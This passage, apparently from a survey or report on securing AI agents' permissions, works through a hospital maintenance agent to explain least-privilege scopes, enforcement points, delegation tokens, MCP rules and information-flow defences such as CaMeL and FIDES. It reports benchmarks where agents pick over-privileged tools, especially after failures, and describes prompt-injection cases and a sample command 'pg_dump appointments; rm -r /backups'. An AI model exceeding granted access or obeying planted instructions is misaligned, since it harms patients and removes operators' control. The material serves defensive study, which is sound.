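Here *xₛ* is 1 if the solver chooses scope *s* and 0 otherwise. The solver weights each scope by the number of operations it allows. Choosing the narrowest scope for each call separately doesn't always give the best answer. Suppose an agent needs two operations, and the narrowest scope for each allows three, with no overlap, so together they allow six. A third scope that covers both needs and allows five operations would be a better choice.

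The user can refuse the chosen scopes or allow them once, for the current session, or always. MiniScope keeps the user's real credentials and blocks any call outside the approved scopes, so a misleading plan does not help an attacker unless the user approves it.

In tests on ten real services, including Gmail and Slack, MiniScope added 1% to 6% to the running time. Zhu and colleagues also asked models to choose the scopes. GPT 5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash found the best set in 70% to 83% of cases, and two open models did so in 20% to 34%. The models did worst on services with many overlapping scopes and on tasks that involved several services.

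The solver also found that six connectors, which link chatbots to outside services, requested more access than they needed. ChatGPT's Gmail connector requested scopes that allowed 50 operations when 32 would have been enough. The extra access included changing and deleting emails, although the connector only let users read them.

In a simulation of three months of Gmail use, MiniScope still had to ask for confirmation on 18% to 60% of requests, depending on how cautious the simulated user was. Its scopes are also much coarser than Progent's rules. A scope for sending email allows any message to any address, because scopes specify kinds of operation and not the particular recipients or amounts that a task involves (*Beyond OAuth*, 2026).

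Sometimes a task has no single smallest permission. Xu (2026), in *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization*, studied the permission tables that Microsoft and Google publish. To read the description of a project in BigQuery, Google's data-analysis service, an agent can use either of two scopes. One allows 286 operations across 10 services, including changes to BigQuery data. The other allows 565 operations across 27 services but is read-only. Neither contains the other. MiniScope would favour the first because it allows fewer operations, but a company more worried about deletion than disclosure would want the second.

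Xu generated tasks from these tables and found that about 30% of those for Microsoft Graph, which covers services such as Outlook, had two or more smallest permissions of this kind, compared with about 3% for Google. These figures don't measure how often real agents face the choice, because the tasks weren't drawn from agents' work. Xu recommends showing the alternatives to whoever approves the permission. At the hospital, that person would have to decide whether an agent that can read everything is safer than one that can change a little.

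### Do agents choose more power than they need?

Precise rules would matter less if agents reliably chose the tool with the fewest permissions that could do the job. Yang, Bu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Lower Privileges Suffice* with ToolPrivBench, a set of 544 simulated tasks. Each task comes with three tools with modest permissions and three with broader ones. Any of the six can complete the task, so an agent never needs the broader permissions. The agent has up to five turns, and the modest tools sometimes fail for reasons unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection.

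The researchers counted how often an agent used a powerful tool when it had a less powerful one it hadn't yet tried. Six of the eleven models did so in more than 30% of tasks. The small open model Qwen3-8B had the highest rate, 64.9%, while Claude 4.6 Sonnet, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 were below 10%.

Failures made even the better models more likely to choose powerful tools. GPT-5.2 chose one immediately in only 5 tasks, but did so in 13 after one modest tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed. The hospital agent could behave similarly if the database is slow at 3 a.m. and its usual commands time out. A mistake with an administrator's tool would also be hardest to fix at that hour.

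These are not the newest models, and simulated tools with a guaranteed harmless alternative are simpler than real ones. But *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes another test, FORTIS, which found substantial use of excess permissions among ten models, including the newer GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

Ordinary safety training did not fix excess tool use. Yang and colleagues trained two small models to refuse harmful requests. Both became much safer on a standard test of harmful behaviour, but excess tool use fell only from 68.8% to 62.5% in one and rose from 50.4% to 60.7% in the other. Instructing models to prefer modest tools helped, though less so after tools had failed. Training aimed specifically at excess tool use worked better, reducing Qwen3-8B's rate from 64.9% to 27.0% with little loss of general ability.

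An easier remedy is to label the tools. *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?* (2026) reran the 544 tasks on eight models with each tool's level of privilege in its description. The rate of over-privileged tool use fell by up to 19.3 percentage points, while irrelevant labels in the same format had no such effect. With the best combination of labels and instructions, the agent completed 51.1% of tasks without using a powerful tool, up from 18.8%.

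That still leaves nearly half the tasks in that best case, so the hospital should not give its agent an administrator's tool and rely on a label. If the agent needs the tool once a year, an engineer can provide it then. *SudoBench* (2026), a test of whether agents respect limits on who may request what, supports having software enforce every refusal that a program can check. It also found that models fail on authorised requests, and enforcing refusals cannot correct those failures.

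### Wrong rules and commands without clear arguments

A harness will enforce a rule even if the rule is wrong. Suppose the hospital's endoscopy clinic reserves two nurses for a long procedure by entering the same booking twice. The duplicates rule would let the agent cancel one of each pair, and no check would block the cancellations because they all meet the rule's conditions. The maximum of 20 cancellations an hour would limit the damage, but the agent could still cancel 280 of these bookings in a night, between 18:00 and 08:00. Staff could find the mistake beforehand by having the agent only propose cancellations for a few weeks and asking each clinic to check the list.

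A rule can also be too strict. In one of Ma and colleagues' tests, the user asked an agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it. The account number appeared only in the bill, which an attacker could have altered, so their defence blocked the payment even though no attack was under way. A looser rule would have allowed the payment, but it would also have allowed the agent to pay a forged bill.

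Rules over arguments work best when each argument has a definite meaning, such as a booking number or an amount of money, and are harder to write for free text. In another test, the user asked the agent to summarise an article and send the summary to a colleague, Alice. The article contained an instruction to send Alice a link to a suspicious website, and the agent followed it. The recipient was correct, and no simple rule could have identified which sentences belonged in the message.

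A shell command is free text that a computer executes. Suppose a rule allows any command that begins with "pg_dump", PostgreSQL's backup program. The command "pg_dump appointments; rm -r /backups" satisfies the rule but also deletes the backup folder. Forbidding semicolons would not be enough, because a shell has many other ways to join commands, and a pattern that excluded them all would probably block legitimate work too.

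Screen clicks contain even less information. An agent that operates a computer through its screen may send only the coordinates of a click, and the button at those coordinates changes with the page. Progent does not cover such agents. Shi and colleagues suggest confining clicks to the region of the screen that shows an approved application, but "Cancel booking" and "Print booking" may be next to each other in the same window. For browsers, Christodorescu and colleagues point to ceLLMate, which applies rules to the web requests that clicks produce. A request to cancel booking 5512 contains the operation and the booking number, wherever the button was.

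A sandbox like the one described earlier can limit the effects of a shell command without interpreting its text. *Permission Denied* (2026) tests coding agents that can reach only listed network addresses and write only in a small workspace. Such limits would have protected the backup folder, but they would not distinguish a duplicate booking from a genuine one, because the operating system detects only a connection to the database.

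Narrow tools, such as the function for merging duplicate bookings described earlier, avoid much of the difficulty because they give the harness definite values to check. But an engineer has to write and maintain each tool, and the agent cannot make a repair that no tool covers.

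## Where should permission be checked?

A policy has no effect on the hospital agent until a program checks each request against it and can refuse requests that violate it. Security engineers call the place where this check happens an enforcement point. The hospital can choose among several, which differ in the information available at each and how easily an agent can bypass them.

### The reference monitor

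In the early 1970s, the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, assumed that one of these people was malicious and already had a legitimate account. The study's proposed defence was a reference monitor, a mechanism that compares every attempt to use data, devices or programs with a list of what the user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

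- It checks every access, without exception.
- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Anderson found that a commercial computer of the time, the Honeywell 635, failed all three. The hardware confined each user's program to its own area of memory, but most of the operating system ran with that check turned off, even when acting for a user. Treating the operating system as part of the monitor would not have helped, because with its supporting software it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to test completely, and testers had already broken into it several times.

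An instruction in an agent's prompt, such as "never send patient data outside the hospital", also fails all three. Nothing checks the model's requests against the instruction before they take effect, and a script the model starts can open connections without involving the model again. Anyone who can get text into the prompt can try to override the instruction. Finally, applying the instruction depends on the entire model, and Christodorescu and colleagues point out that nobody can prove a language model will always enforce a policy correctly.

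Testing the instruction does not solve this problem. Anderson made the same point about "tiger teams", groups that tested computers by trying to break into them. If a team failed to break in, the owner still did not know whether the system was secure. A hospital that tries 500 prompt injections without success knows only that those 500 failed, and an attacker could write a different one.

Surapani and colleagues still recommend training models to refuse unauthorised actions, because it leaves fewer bad requests for other checks to catch. But they want the final decision to be made outside the model. Training rewards a measurable substitute for what developers want, and models sometimes learn to satisfy the substitute in ways that defeat its purpose.

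### One request, four enforcement points

Suppose the hospital lets its agent write and run Python scripts to repair unusual faults. An attacker writes in the error log that the database supplier needs tonight's bookings, with patients' phone numbers, and gives an upload address. The agent writes a script that copies the bookings into a file and uploads it, then asks the harness to run the script.

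The harness has the most information about the task, including the open ticket, the text of the script and the agent's earlier calls. It could refuse any script that contains an outside address. But a script can assemble an address from fragments, and the harness does not check each step once the script is running. An agent that can edit the harness's settings may also be able to turn off the check. Christodorescu and colleagues classify an attack that made the coding agent Amp run arbitrary commands as a failure of tamper resistance.

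If the harness allows the script, it runs inside a sandbox enforced by the operating system, which controls which files the script and any programs it starts can open. The sandbox can therefore stop the script from searching the server for forgotten passwords or tokens, like the one the PocketOS agent found in an unrelated file. But it has to allow a connection to the database, because most repairs need one, and it cannot distinguish a script that uses the connection for a repair from one that uses it to steal data.

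The database receives the agent's credential and the query, and rejects the query because the agent's account has no right to read the phone number column. If the script resubmits the query without that column, the database returns dates, clinics and patient numbers, which the agent reads every night. The database has no information about the planted log line or where the script will send the data.

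The upload then passes through a network gateway, a server that handles all traffic leaving the agent's machine. The gateway blocks the upload because its destination is not on the hospital's list of approved addresses. If the attacker had used an account at an approved site, such as the supplier's real support service, the gateway would probably have allowed the upload. Encryption normally hides the file's contents from the gateway, unless the hospital sets up the gateway to decrypt traffic.

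| Enforcement point | Information it has | What it can miss | What happens if it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harness | The task, the tool call and earlier calls | What a script does after it starts | The script runs with all the access that the other three allow |
| Sandbox | Files, programs and connections the script tries to use | The purpose of a permitted connection | The script can use any file or password its account can read on that machine |
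| Database | The credential, the query and the records | Why the agent wants the data and where it will go | The script can read or change records outside the agent's job |
| Network gateway | The destination and amount of data | Encrypted contents and misuse of approved sites | Patient data leaves the hospital, and nobody can recall it |

Surapani and colleagues compare six places to check permission and find that moving a check from the model towards the data generally makes it harder to bypass but leaves it with less information about the task. In their example, a calendar invitation tells an assistant to email the user's salary details to an outside address. A gateway at the mail service receives a valid token and an outside recipient but no information about the task, so it has to either block all outside email or let this message through.

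Phone apps avoid much of this trade-off. An app has to ask the operating system for a protected service, so a single check at that point applies to a request with a clear meaning, and the app cannot bypass the check. Christodorescu and colleagues note that agents have no equivalent layer between a task in ordinary language and the tool calls that carry it out.

None of the hospital's four enforcement points fully meets Anderson's third requirement, since modern operating systems and database programs are far larger than the ones Anderson considered too large to test completely. A harness can be smaller, but that does not prove it correct. *Agentao* (Jin, Jiao and Tong, 2026) describes a harness in which the model only proposes actions and the host application authorises them, and states that the harness offers no formal safety guarantee. Using several enforcement points partly compensates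 for the lack of proof, because if a request exploits a fault in one, another may still block it.

Silverlock, in *The Agent Access Model*, proposes putting checks in both the harness and the network, so that a bug in the harness does not also open the network. This works only if the two checks fail independently, but both use the same policies and the same record of what the task may still do, and an error in either of these could defeat both checks. Silverlock wants the checks to refuse requests if they cannot reach this shared information. At the hospital, a failure of the policy server would then stop the night's repairs, so an engineer on call would need a separate way in.

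Cloudflare, which sells network and security services, published Silverlock's proposal. Silverlock calls it a reference architecture and reports no results from a deployment.

### Delay and interrupted work

Checking permission in several places can slow an agent or block legitimate work. Surapani and colleagues rate the delay from sandboxes and gateways as moderate and the delay from a guard beside the model as low, but they give no timings. The timings given earlier, such as those for Jiang and colleagues' browser check, are for other kinds of check.

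As with those checks, a short delay on each call is unlikely to matter much for overnight maintenance. A clinician waiting for an answer might notice it more, especially if the agent needed many calls.

Blocked work could be a bigger problem for the hospital. A script that rebuilds an index may need temporary space outside the folder that the sandbox allows, or a repair may require a download from a site that isn't on the gateway's list. Silverlock concedes that broad restrictions will block harmless actions as well as malicious ones, but does not estimate how often.

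A sandbox can also save staff time. If a script can write only to a disposable folder and has no network access, the hospital may not need anyone to approve each command. To measure both effects, the hospital could have the agent work on the same set of past faults on a test copy, with and without the sandbox and gateway. It could then compare how many repairs the agent completed, how long it took and how many approvals it requested.

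### Whose authority does the agent use?

The database can check the agent's credential correctly and still make the wrong decision if the credential represents the wrong person. Surapani and colleagues list the principals a credential could represent in an agent system, meaning the people, organisations and programs whose authority matters to a request. They arrange these principals in five layers, numbered 0 to 4.

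| Layer | Principal | Hospital example |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Human user | The database manager who asks for overnight repairs |
| 1 | Operator | The IT department that deploys the agent and sets its policy |
| 2 | Main agent | The maintenance agent |
| 3 | Helper agent | An agent that reads the logs for it |
| 4 | Tool or service | The appointment database |

Authority should pass down the layers, and each principal should receive no more than the one above it is allowed to give. For example, the database manager cannot authorise the agent to read billing records if the IT department forbids it. The appointment database is a service that the agent needs permission to use, but it can also contain text that an attacker wrote. Surapani and colleagues describe prompt injection as an attempt to give this text, which comes from layer 4, the user's authority from layer 0.

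An agent can act under its own identity or the user's. Its own identity makes sense for overnight repairs, because no user is present and the hospital can limit the account to maintenance. But if the agent uses the same account during the day and a receptionist asks about a patient, the agent might answer using records that the receptionist has no right to see.

If the agent instead signs in as the receptionist, it has too much access and the logs don't show who changed a record, as with the shared accounts described earlier. Surapani and colleagues cite a 2026 survey by the Cloud Security Alliance and Strata in which only 28% of organisations could trace agents' actions to a responsible person in all their systems.

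A safer arrangement identifies both the person and the agent, and allows only what both may do for the current task:

*allowed access = user's access ∩ agent's access ∩ task's access*

Silverlock's design calculates this kind of limit before the task starts, then applies any further rules set by the data's owner. Token Exchange, a published extension of OAuth, can record the identities of both the user and the program acting for them. Its tokens can also name any programs that acted earlier in the chain.

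Microsoft recommends giving each agent its own lasting identity, a named human owner and a written purpose, and then adding higher privileges only for the workflow that needs them. It also recommends that every service check a request again instead of trusting the agent that passed it on.

Permission is harder to check when several people share an agent. Suppose an oncologist and a receptionist use the same chat channel. The oncologist asks the agent to summarise a patient's case, and the receptionist then asks why the patient is coming in on Tuesday. The agent already has the diagnosis in its prompt, so it can answer without making a new request that the database could refuse.

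Silverlock calls this the multiplayer access control problem and knows of no widely deployed system that solves it from end to end. The hospital could give each person a separate session, or limit the shared agent to information that everyone in the channel may see, but either option makes the agent less useful for joint work. As evidence of the risk, Silverlock cites CI-Work, which simulated office workflows and found privacy-violation rates between 15.8% and 50.9%.

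### The confused deputy

A program with more authority than its user can become a "confused deputy", which misuses its own authority on the user's behalf. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* (1988) describes an accident at Tymshare, a company that rented out time on its computers. Tymshare's compiler, a program that translates code, also recorded statistics in a protected folder, so the company gave it permission to write to any file in that folder.

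The folder also held Tymshare's billing records. Users could ask the compiler to write debugging information to a file of their choice, and one user gave the name of the billing file. The user didn't have permission to change that file, but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite it, and the billing information was lost.

Hardy's explanation is that the compiler had two sources of authority, its own and the user's, and no way to state which one it was using. Tymshare added a command for switching between them, but some programs turned out to need more than two. Anderson's *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* (1972), an earlier Air Force report, had noted a related weakness in most systems of the time, whose operating-system services could not determine who had called them.

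The hospital agent becomes a confused deputy when it uses its maintenance account to answer the receptionist, or when it follows an instruction planted in the error log. Surapani and colleagues note that agents make the problem harder. An agent's choices vary with its prompt, and the harmful request may be hidden in a document it was supposed to read, whereas the compiler followed fixed code and received an explicit file name.

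Hardy's remedy was a capability, an unforgeable reference that both identifies an object and gives permission to use it. The user would hand the compiler a capability for the debugging file instead of the file's name. A user who had no capability for the billing file could not pass one on, so the compiler would never use its own authority by mistake. The hospital could similarly give the agent a reference that works only for bookings 5511 and 5512, instead of an account that can change any booking.

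This would prevent the agent from changing any other booking, but it could still cancel the wrong one of the two. Similarly, an agent that is authorised to hold references to both patient records and an outside mailbox could still send the records to that mailbox. Surapani and colleagues found no agent framework that applies capabilities all the way from the user to the final service.

### Passing authority to helpers

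Main agents often divide work among helpers, and sharing a credential is the easiest way to give them access. If the maintenance agent shares its database token with the helper that reads the log, the helper can also cancel bookings, which reading the log doesn't require. A prompt injection in the log can then make the helper cancel them.

The helper should receive only the part of the agent's access that its job needs:

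*helper's access ⊆ main agent's access ∩ access needed for the helper's job*

Surapani and colleagues describe macaroons, tokens to which any holder can add restrictions. The issuer starts with a secret key *k* and a token identifier. Each restriction *cᵢ* then produces a new signature from the previous one:

*s₀ = HMAC(k, identifier)*

*sᵢ = HMAC(sᵢ₋₁, cᵢ)*

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a text into a code that is impractical to reverse. Suppose the main agent has a token that permits reading the logs and changing bookings, with signature *s₁*. The agent adds the restriction "read the error log only", calculates *s₂* from *s₁* and the restriction, and gives the helper the restricted token without *s₁*. The helper can add another restriction, such as a time limit, but it cannot remove the existing one because it cannot recover *s₁*. The issuer has the original key *k*, so it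 can recalculate the chain and detect any missing or altered restriction.

This works only if the database can interpret each restriction. It can enforce "error log only", but not "whatever is needed to investigate the fault". Organisations also use different names for permissions, so a service may be unable to check whether a token from another organisation permits less than the original.

Surapani and colleagues found that none of the three cases they assessed automatically narrowed authority at each handover: the Model Context Protocol with OAuth, Amazon's Bedrock Agents and an illustrative workflow between two companies. They used specifications and documentation instead of live tests. In Bedrock, a main agent calls a helper with its role's permissions, not a reduced version of what the user delegated.

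### Keeping credentials out of the agent's reach

Narrow permissions are less useful if an attacker can steal a broader credential. A simple API key, which is a long password for programs, works for anyone who has it. A credential broker reduces this risk by supplying credentials outside the model's environment, as Anthropic's proxy does with tokens from its vault.

In Silverlock's design, the hospital's repair of a duplicate booking would work as follows:

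1. A monitoring ticket starts the task. An access service sets a limit, such as cancelling duplicates in dermatology during the next ten minutes.
2. The broker issues a token for that task, linked to a secret key that the harness holds. The model never receives the key.
3. The model asks to cancel booking 5512. The harness fixes every detail of the request and has the access service check it.
4. The harness sends that exact request with the token and a proof that it holds the key.
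5. The booking service checks the token, the proof and its own rules before cancelling the booking.

An attacker who copied the token could not use it without the key. The proof in step 4 relies on a standard called DPoP, which covers a web request's type and address but not its contents. A fault after the request is checked but before it is sent could therefore change the booking number without invalidating the proof. Silverlock addresses this by requiring the harness to send exactly the request that the access service approved.

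The broker also has to identify the agent before it can issue anything, and the agent would seem to need a credential for that. Surapani and colleagues recommend a separate credential that proves only which program is running. The program can use this credential to request a task token, but not to access bookings.

A broker can itself become a confused deputy. If it attached the hospital's token to every request it received, a malicious script on the same machine could use the token without seeing it. The broker has to check which task sent the request, what action the request would perform and which service will receive it. The hospital also has to guard the broker closely, because an attacker who took it over could obtain credentials for many tasks.

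### What the current protocols require

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is an open standard for connecting AI applications to outside tools, which run on programs called MCP servers. Surapani and colleagues cite a study that found 177,436 agent tools in public MCP repositories. The protocol uses OAuth for authorisation over the web.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), from the revision of 28 July, sets three main rules for tokens:

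- The application has to name the server for which it wants a token.
- The server has to reject tokens issued for any other server.
- A server that calls another service has to use a separate token, and must not pass on the one it received.

Suppose the hospital agent uses one MCP server for staff rotas and another for bookings. If an attacker takes over the rota server and steals the agent's token, the booking server will reject that token. The ban on forwarding tokens addresses a different danger. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* warns that a service may mistake a forwarded token for the MCP server's own, or assume that another service has already checked it.

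These rules do not cover every MCP connection, because Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional and excludes servers that communicate with the application through a channel on the same machine. Under an earlier MCP draft, these servers should take credentials from their environment, the settings available to a running program. If scripts written by the agent run in the same environment, they may be able to read those credentials, as happened in Anthropic's early design.

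The OAuth rules are still changing. MCP builds on OAuth 2.1, which was still a draft on 16 August 2026, according to Surapani and colleagues. OAuth 2.0 and several extensions, including Token Exchange, are already published standards.

The current version of MCP also lets an application start with narrow permissions and request more when a server refuses an operation. Silverlock recommends keeping any increase within the limit set at the start of the task. Otherwise, an agent could gradually obtain the broad access that the hospital initially withheld.

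Even a server that follows all these rules may receive a token that allows it to change bookings but does not specify which bookings or which repair. MCP controls the connection between an application and a server but does not preserve the full chain from the user through any helpers. The hospital would have to add those details to its own tokens and check them in the harness or the booking server.

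## How can rules cover a series of actions?

The hospital's agent may read appointment records, because it needs them to find duplicates. It may also post questions on the database supplier's public forum, because the supplier's engineers answer there. One night it reads the oncology bookings and then, still within its permissions, posts a question about a fault with forty of the bookings pasted in as an example.

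A check on the forum post alone would find an approved address and ordinary text. The post is harmful because of what the agent read earlier, and a harness that checks each call in isolation has no record of that. Removing either permission would prevent the leak, and analyzing the combined permissions before deployment might lead the hospital to do so, but the agent needs both for its work, so the hospital needs a rule about the order of actions. Surapani and colleagues call a check "path-aware" if it takes earlier calls into account.

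### A machine with two states

Schneider (2000), in *Enforceable Security Policies*, expresses such rules as security automata. A security automaton is an abstract machine that changes state as a program acts. It has a set of states *Q*, one or more starting states, a set *I* of possible actions, and a function that gives the states that can follow each combination of state and action:

*δ: Q × I → 2^Q*

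Here *2^Q* means the set of all subsets of *Q*. If the function gives an empty subset for an action, the monitor stops the program before the action takes effect.

Schneider's first example forbids sending messages after reading a file. The hospital's version would forbid sending data outside after the agent reads patient data. The machine for this rule has two states, "nothing read" and "data read". It starts in "nothing read", where the agent may do anything. Reading patient data moves the machine to "data read", and no action moves it back. In that state the agent may do anything except send data outside, because the machine has no next state for that action. The harness would block the forum post, but it would have allowed the same call before the agent read the bookings.

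Schneider's monitor stops the program at the first violation, but Schneider notes that replacing the violating step with an acceptable one makes no material difference. A harness can therefore block the violating call and let the agent continue, as Progent does.

The machine would block too much because it records only whether the agent has read patient data, not what the agent did with it. It would block even a forum post that contained only an error code. The hospital agent reads bookings within minutes of starting work, so it would spend the rest of the night unable to ask the supplier for help.

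### What a monitor can enforce

A monitor that can only watch one run of a program and stop it before a violation can enforce only safety properties, which are rules that a bad thing never happens. Schneider derives this from three conditions that any such rule has to meet:

- The monitor can judge each run by itself, without comparing it with other possible runs.
- Once a run has broken the rule, nothing the program does later can repair it.
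- Every run that breaks the rule does so after a finite number of steps.

The rule about sending nothing after reading patient data meets all three, but a rule that something good must eventually happen does not. Suppose the hospital requires the agent to eventually restore every booking it cancels by mistake. However long the agent delays, it could still restore the booking later, so the monitor can never declare a violation. A more powerful monitor, which can suppress the agent's actions and insert its own, can enforce some rules that are not safety properties. For example, it might restore the bookings itself.

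Adding a deadline turns such a rule into a safety property. Schneider's example is a limit on how long anyone may wait for a resource. But a monitor still can't enforce some safety properties. If the rule is that no clinic waits more than ten minutes for the database, a monitor that can only block the agent's actions can detect a missed deadline but can't stop time from passing.

Full secrecy fails the first condition. Suppose the agent posts "all systems normal" on a public page if a certain politician has no oncology booking, and "minor delays" if there is one. Neither message contains patient data, but an outsider who knows the pattern can learn about the booking. A monitor that watches only what the agent did cannot detect this, because the leak depends on what the agent would have posted if the facts had been different.

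Schneider points out that monitors said to prevent information flow actually enforce a stricter rule, which blocks some harmless actions along with the leak. The two-state machine does this by blocking both posts. Making a rule stricter never causes a violation of a safety property, but it can make the program useless, as when a monitor satisfies every safety property by blocking every action.

### Labels on data

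A more precise rule would follow the data instead of the agent's whole history. The Bell-LaPadula model, which dates from work for the US military in the 1970s, protects secrecy by giving people, programs and files a level and applying two rules:

- A subject may not read data above its own level.
- A subject may not write data to a level below its own.

The second rule applies to the forum post. The agent works with confidential records and the forum is public, so posting there is a write to a lower level.

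The Biba model, from the same decade, reverses both rules to protect the integrity, or trustworthiness, of data. A subject may not read data less trustworthy than itself, or write to data more trustworthy than itself. Under these rules, text that a patient typed into the booking form could never influence the server's settings. But the agent also couldn't read the booking form, which would make it useless for much of its work.

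Information-flow control for agents usually relaxes the reading rule. The agent may read untrusted or secret data, but whatever it produces from that data gets a matching label. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, write the label of a result *z* that comes from *x* and *y* as:

*ℓ_z = ℓ_x ⊔ ℓ_y*

The symbol ⊔ means the least restrictive label that keeps the restrictions of both original labels. Secret data combined with public data gives secret data, and trusted data combined with untrusted data gives untrusted data. A secrecy label can also be a list of permitted readers, and combining two such labels keeps only the readers on both lists. If the oncology and database teams may read a list of bookings, and the database team and the supplier may read an error log, only the database team may read a report that combines the two.

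The harness can then make two checks before a call. One allows a consequential action only if the decision to take it, and in the stricter version its arguments too, came from trusted data. The other allows the agent to send data *d* to recipients *R* only if all of them may read it:

*R ⊆ readers(d)*

Some designs accept a call that passes either check. *Flowsh* (2026), a command shell for agents, explains that data can then reach new readers, but not because of an attacker's influence. This is convenient when a user wants to share a private file with somebody new. Such a design would not have stopped the forum post, because the agent made that mistake with no attacker involved. For patient data, the hospital should always require the check on recipients.

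### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and other researchers proposed in 2025, builds on an arrangement that the programmer Simon Willison had described two years earlier. One model plans and can call tools. A second, "quarantined" model reads untrusted text but has no tools. Suppose the hospital's database manager asks for a summary of tonight's error report by email:

1. The planning model reads only the manager's request and writes a short program that fetches the report, has it summarised and emails the result.
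2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and passes the report to the quarantined model to summarise.
3. The interpreter labels every value in the program and carries the labels over to anything it computes from them.
4. Before each tool call, the interpreter compares the labels on the arguments with the policy. It refuses the email if, for example, the summary comes from data that the recipient may not read.

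An instruction hidden in the report can spoil the summary, but it can't add a step to the program, because the planning model never reads the report.

An attacker may still be able to change the details of a planned step. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*, tested CaMeL in a simulated smart home. The owner asked it to give a daughter access to the front door, using the ID in a recent message. CaMeL planned the right two steps, but text an attacker had added to the message replaced the daughter's ID with the attacker's. A policy that accepted IDs only from trusted sources would have blocked both the attack and the owner's genuine request.

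In other researchers' tests, CaMeL provided strong security but failed to complete many tasks. In one test in *Agent-Sentry* (2026), it blocked 99.3% of attacks but completed only 31.0% of tasks, and it took about six times as long as Progent. In *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), it completed 37.5% of AgentDojo's banking tasks with its policy checks on, about half its rate without them. Both papers present competing systems, so their researchers had little reason to tune CaMeL for the best result. The second paper's own system completed roughly twice as many tasks as CaMeL with checks, and attacks on it succeeded in only 2 of 1,296 runs. The paper also identifies a gap in CaMeL's labelling. When a program fails, CaMeL retries using the error message, but the new attempt starts with no untrusted label even if the message came from untrusted data.

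Planning in advance is also difficult for open-ended work. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts the design to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 calls and 3.7 branches on AgentDojo, because the planner must plan for many things that might appear on the screen. CaMeL also accepts only part of Python and does not let the agent define its own functions, according to *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026). The hospital agent chooses each repair after reading the log, so a planner that could not read the log would need a branch for every fault the log might show.

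### FIDES

FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, lets the agent plan as it goes and hides only the data that would change the label on its conversation. At the hospital it could handle a suspected duplicate as follows:

1. The agent fetches booking 5512. The harness labels the date and clinic as trusted and the patient's typed reason for the visit as untrusted.
2. The conversation contains only trusted data so far. FIDES therefore puts the reason in a variable and shows the model only the variable's name.
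3. The model can pass the variable to a tool without reading it, or have a second model without tools answer a question about it. The answer goes into another variable.
4. If the model needs the text itself, it can open the variable. The conversation then becomes untrusted, and FIDES refuses any later call that the policy reserves for trusted conversations.

FIDES can also restrict the second model's answer to yes or no, or to a choice from a fixed list. The label records this restriction, so a policy can let the agent act on an untrusted "yes" but not on untrusted free text. An attacker could still make the answer wrong, but could hardly fit a new instruction into one word. Costa and colleagues left this feature out of their main tests because few of the tasks needed it.

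On AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the model, 152 injections succeeded against an ordinary agent. FIDES reduced this to 21 by hiding data alone, and to zero once it also enforced the policy. The share of tasks completed without an attack was:

| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary agent, no checks | 75.0% | 70.0% | 98.8% | 93.3% |
| Ordinary agent with label checks | 37.0% | 73.0% | 37.5% | 20.0% |
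| FIDES with label checks | 59.0% | 41.0% | 52.5% | 47.6% |

Hiding untrusted data recovered part of the loss in three of the four applications. In the travel tasks, hiding data helped little because the policy allowed most tools even in an untrusted conversation. GPT-4o also often handled the variables badly in these tasks. With o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68% of the travel tasks.

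The count of zero successful attacks depends on what counts as an attack. AgentDojo's checker recorded three successes against FIDES when FIDES's checks were on, and Costa and colleagues removed them after inspection. Across all the agents, they excluded cases such as actions that the policy allowed and injections that changed only the wording of a text. An attacker could therefore still put a false statement into a summary that a doctor reads.

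FIDES also doesn't prevent the leak through the public status page, because it tracks the data in each call, not what an observer could infer from the agent's choice of calls. Costa and colleagues decided against full secrecy because it would in effect forbid any publicly visible action after the agent had read something secret, a restriction very close to that of the two-state machine.

### Prompt Flow Integrity and SEAgent

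Kim, Choi and Lee (2025), in *Prompt Flow Integrity to Prevent Privilege Escalation in LLM Agents*, divide the work between a trusted agent with full access and an untrusted agent with little or none. Prompt Flow Integrity labels each tool result by its source and treats the result as untrusted unless someone has decided otherwise. The trusted agent receives only an identifier, such as "#DATA0", in place of untrusted text.

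Prompt Flow Integrity asks the user before untrusted data enters the final answer or a call that the untrusted agent could not make itself. It also asks before the trusted agent follows untrusted text as instructions. In an adapted version of AgentDojo with GPT-4o, attackers succeeded in 81% of tasks against an ordinary agent and in none with Prompt Flow Integrity. The ordinary agent completed 12% of tasks without an attack succeeding, compared with 62% with Prompt Flow Integrity. However, the ordinary agent completed 81% if successful attacks don't count against it.

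Kim and colleagues counted an attack as stopped whenever the user received a warning, even though a real user might click "allow". The system produced about 1.5 warnings per task, compared with 4.1 for an agent that asks before every call. At the hospital, nobody would be awake to answer these warnings. The extra model calls also increased running time by 63%.

Ji and colleagues' SEAgent labels tools, agents and databases instead of individual pieces of data. While the agent works, SEAgent builds a graph showing how information passes between them, and it refuses a call if the graph contains a forbidden path. One of its rules blocks email after the agent has used a tool that returns highly sensitive personal data. This rule works much like Schneider's two-state machine and has the same drawback, since it blocks the email even if the message contains no personal data. If no rule matches, SEAgent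 allows the call, so it doesn't block paths that nobody thought to forbid.

SEAgent reduced attack success on AgentDojo from 39.1% to zero. Its task scores come from a different test, API-Bank, where it scored 74.7% on tasks with one tool (70.3% without protection), 71.3% with two (79.3% without) and 67.9% with three or more (63.4% without). SEAgent therefore did little harm to performance on API-Bank, but these scores don't measure how many of AgentDojo's legitimate tasks the same rules would block.

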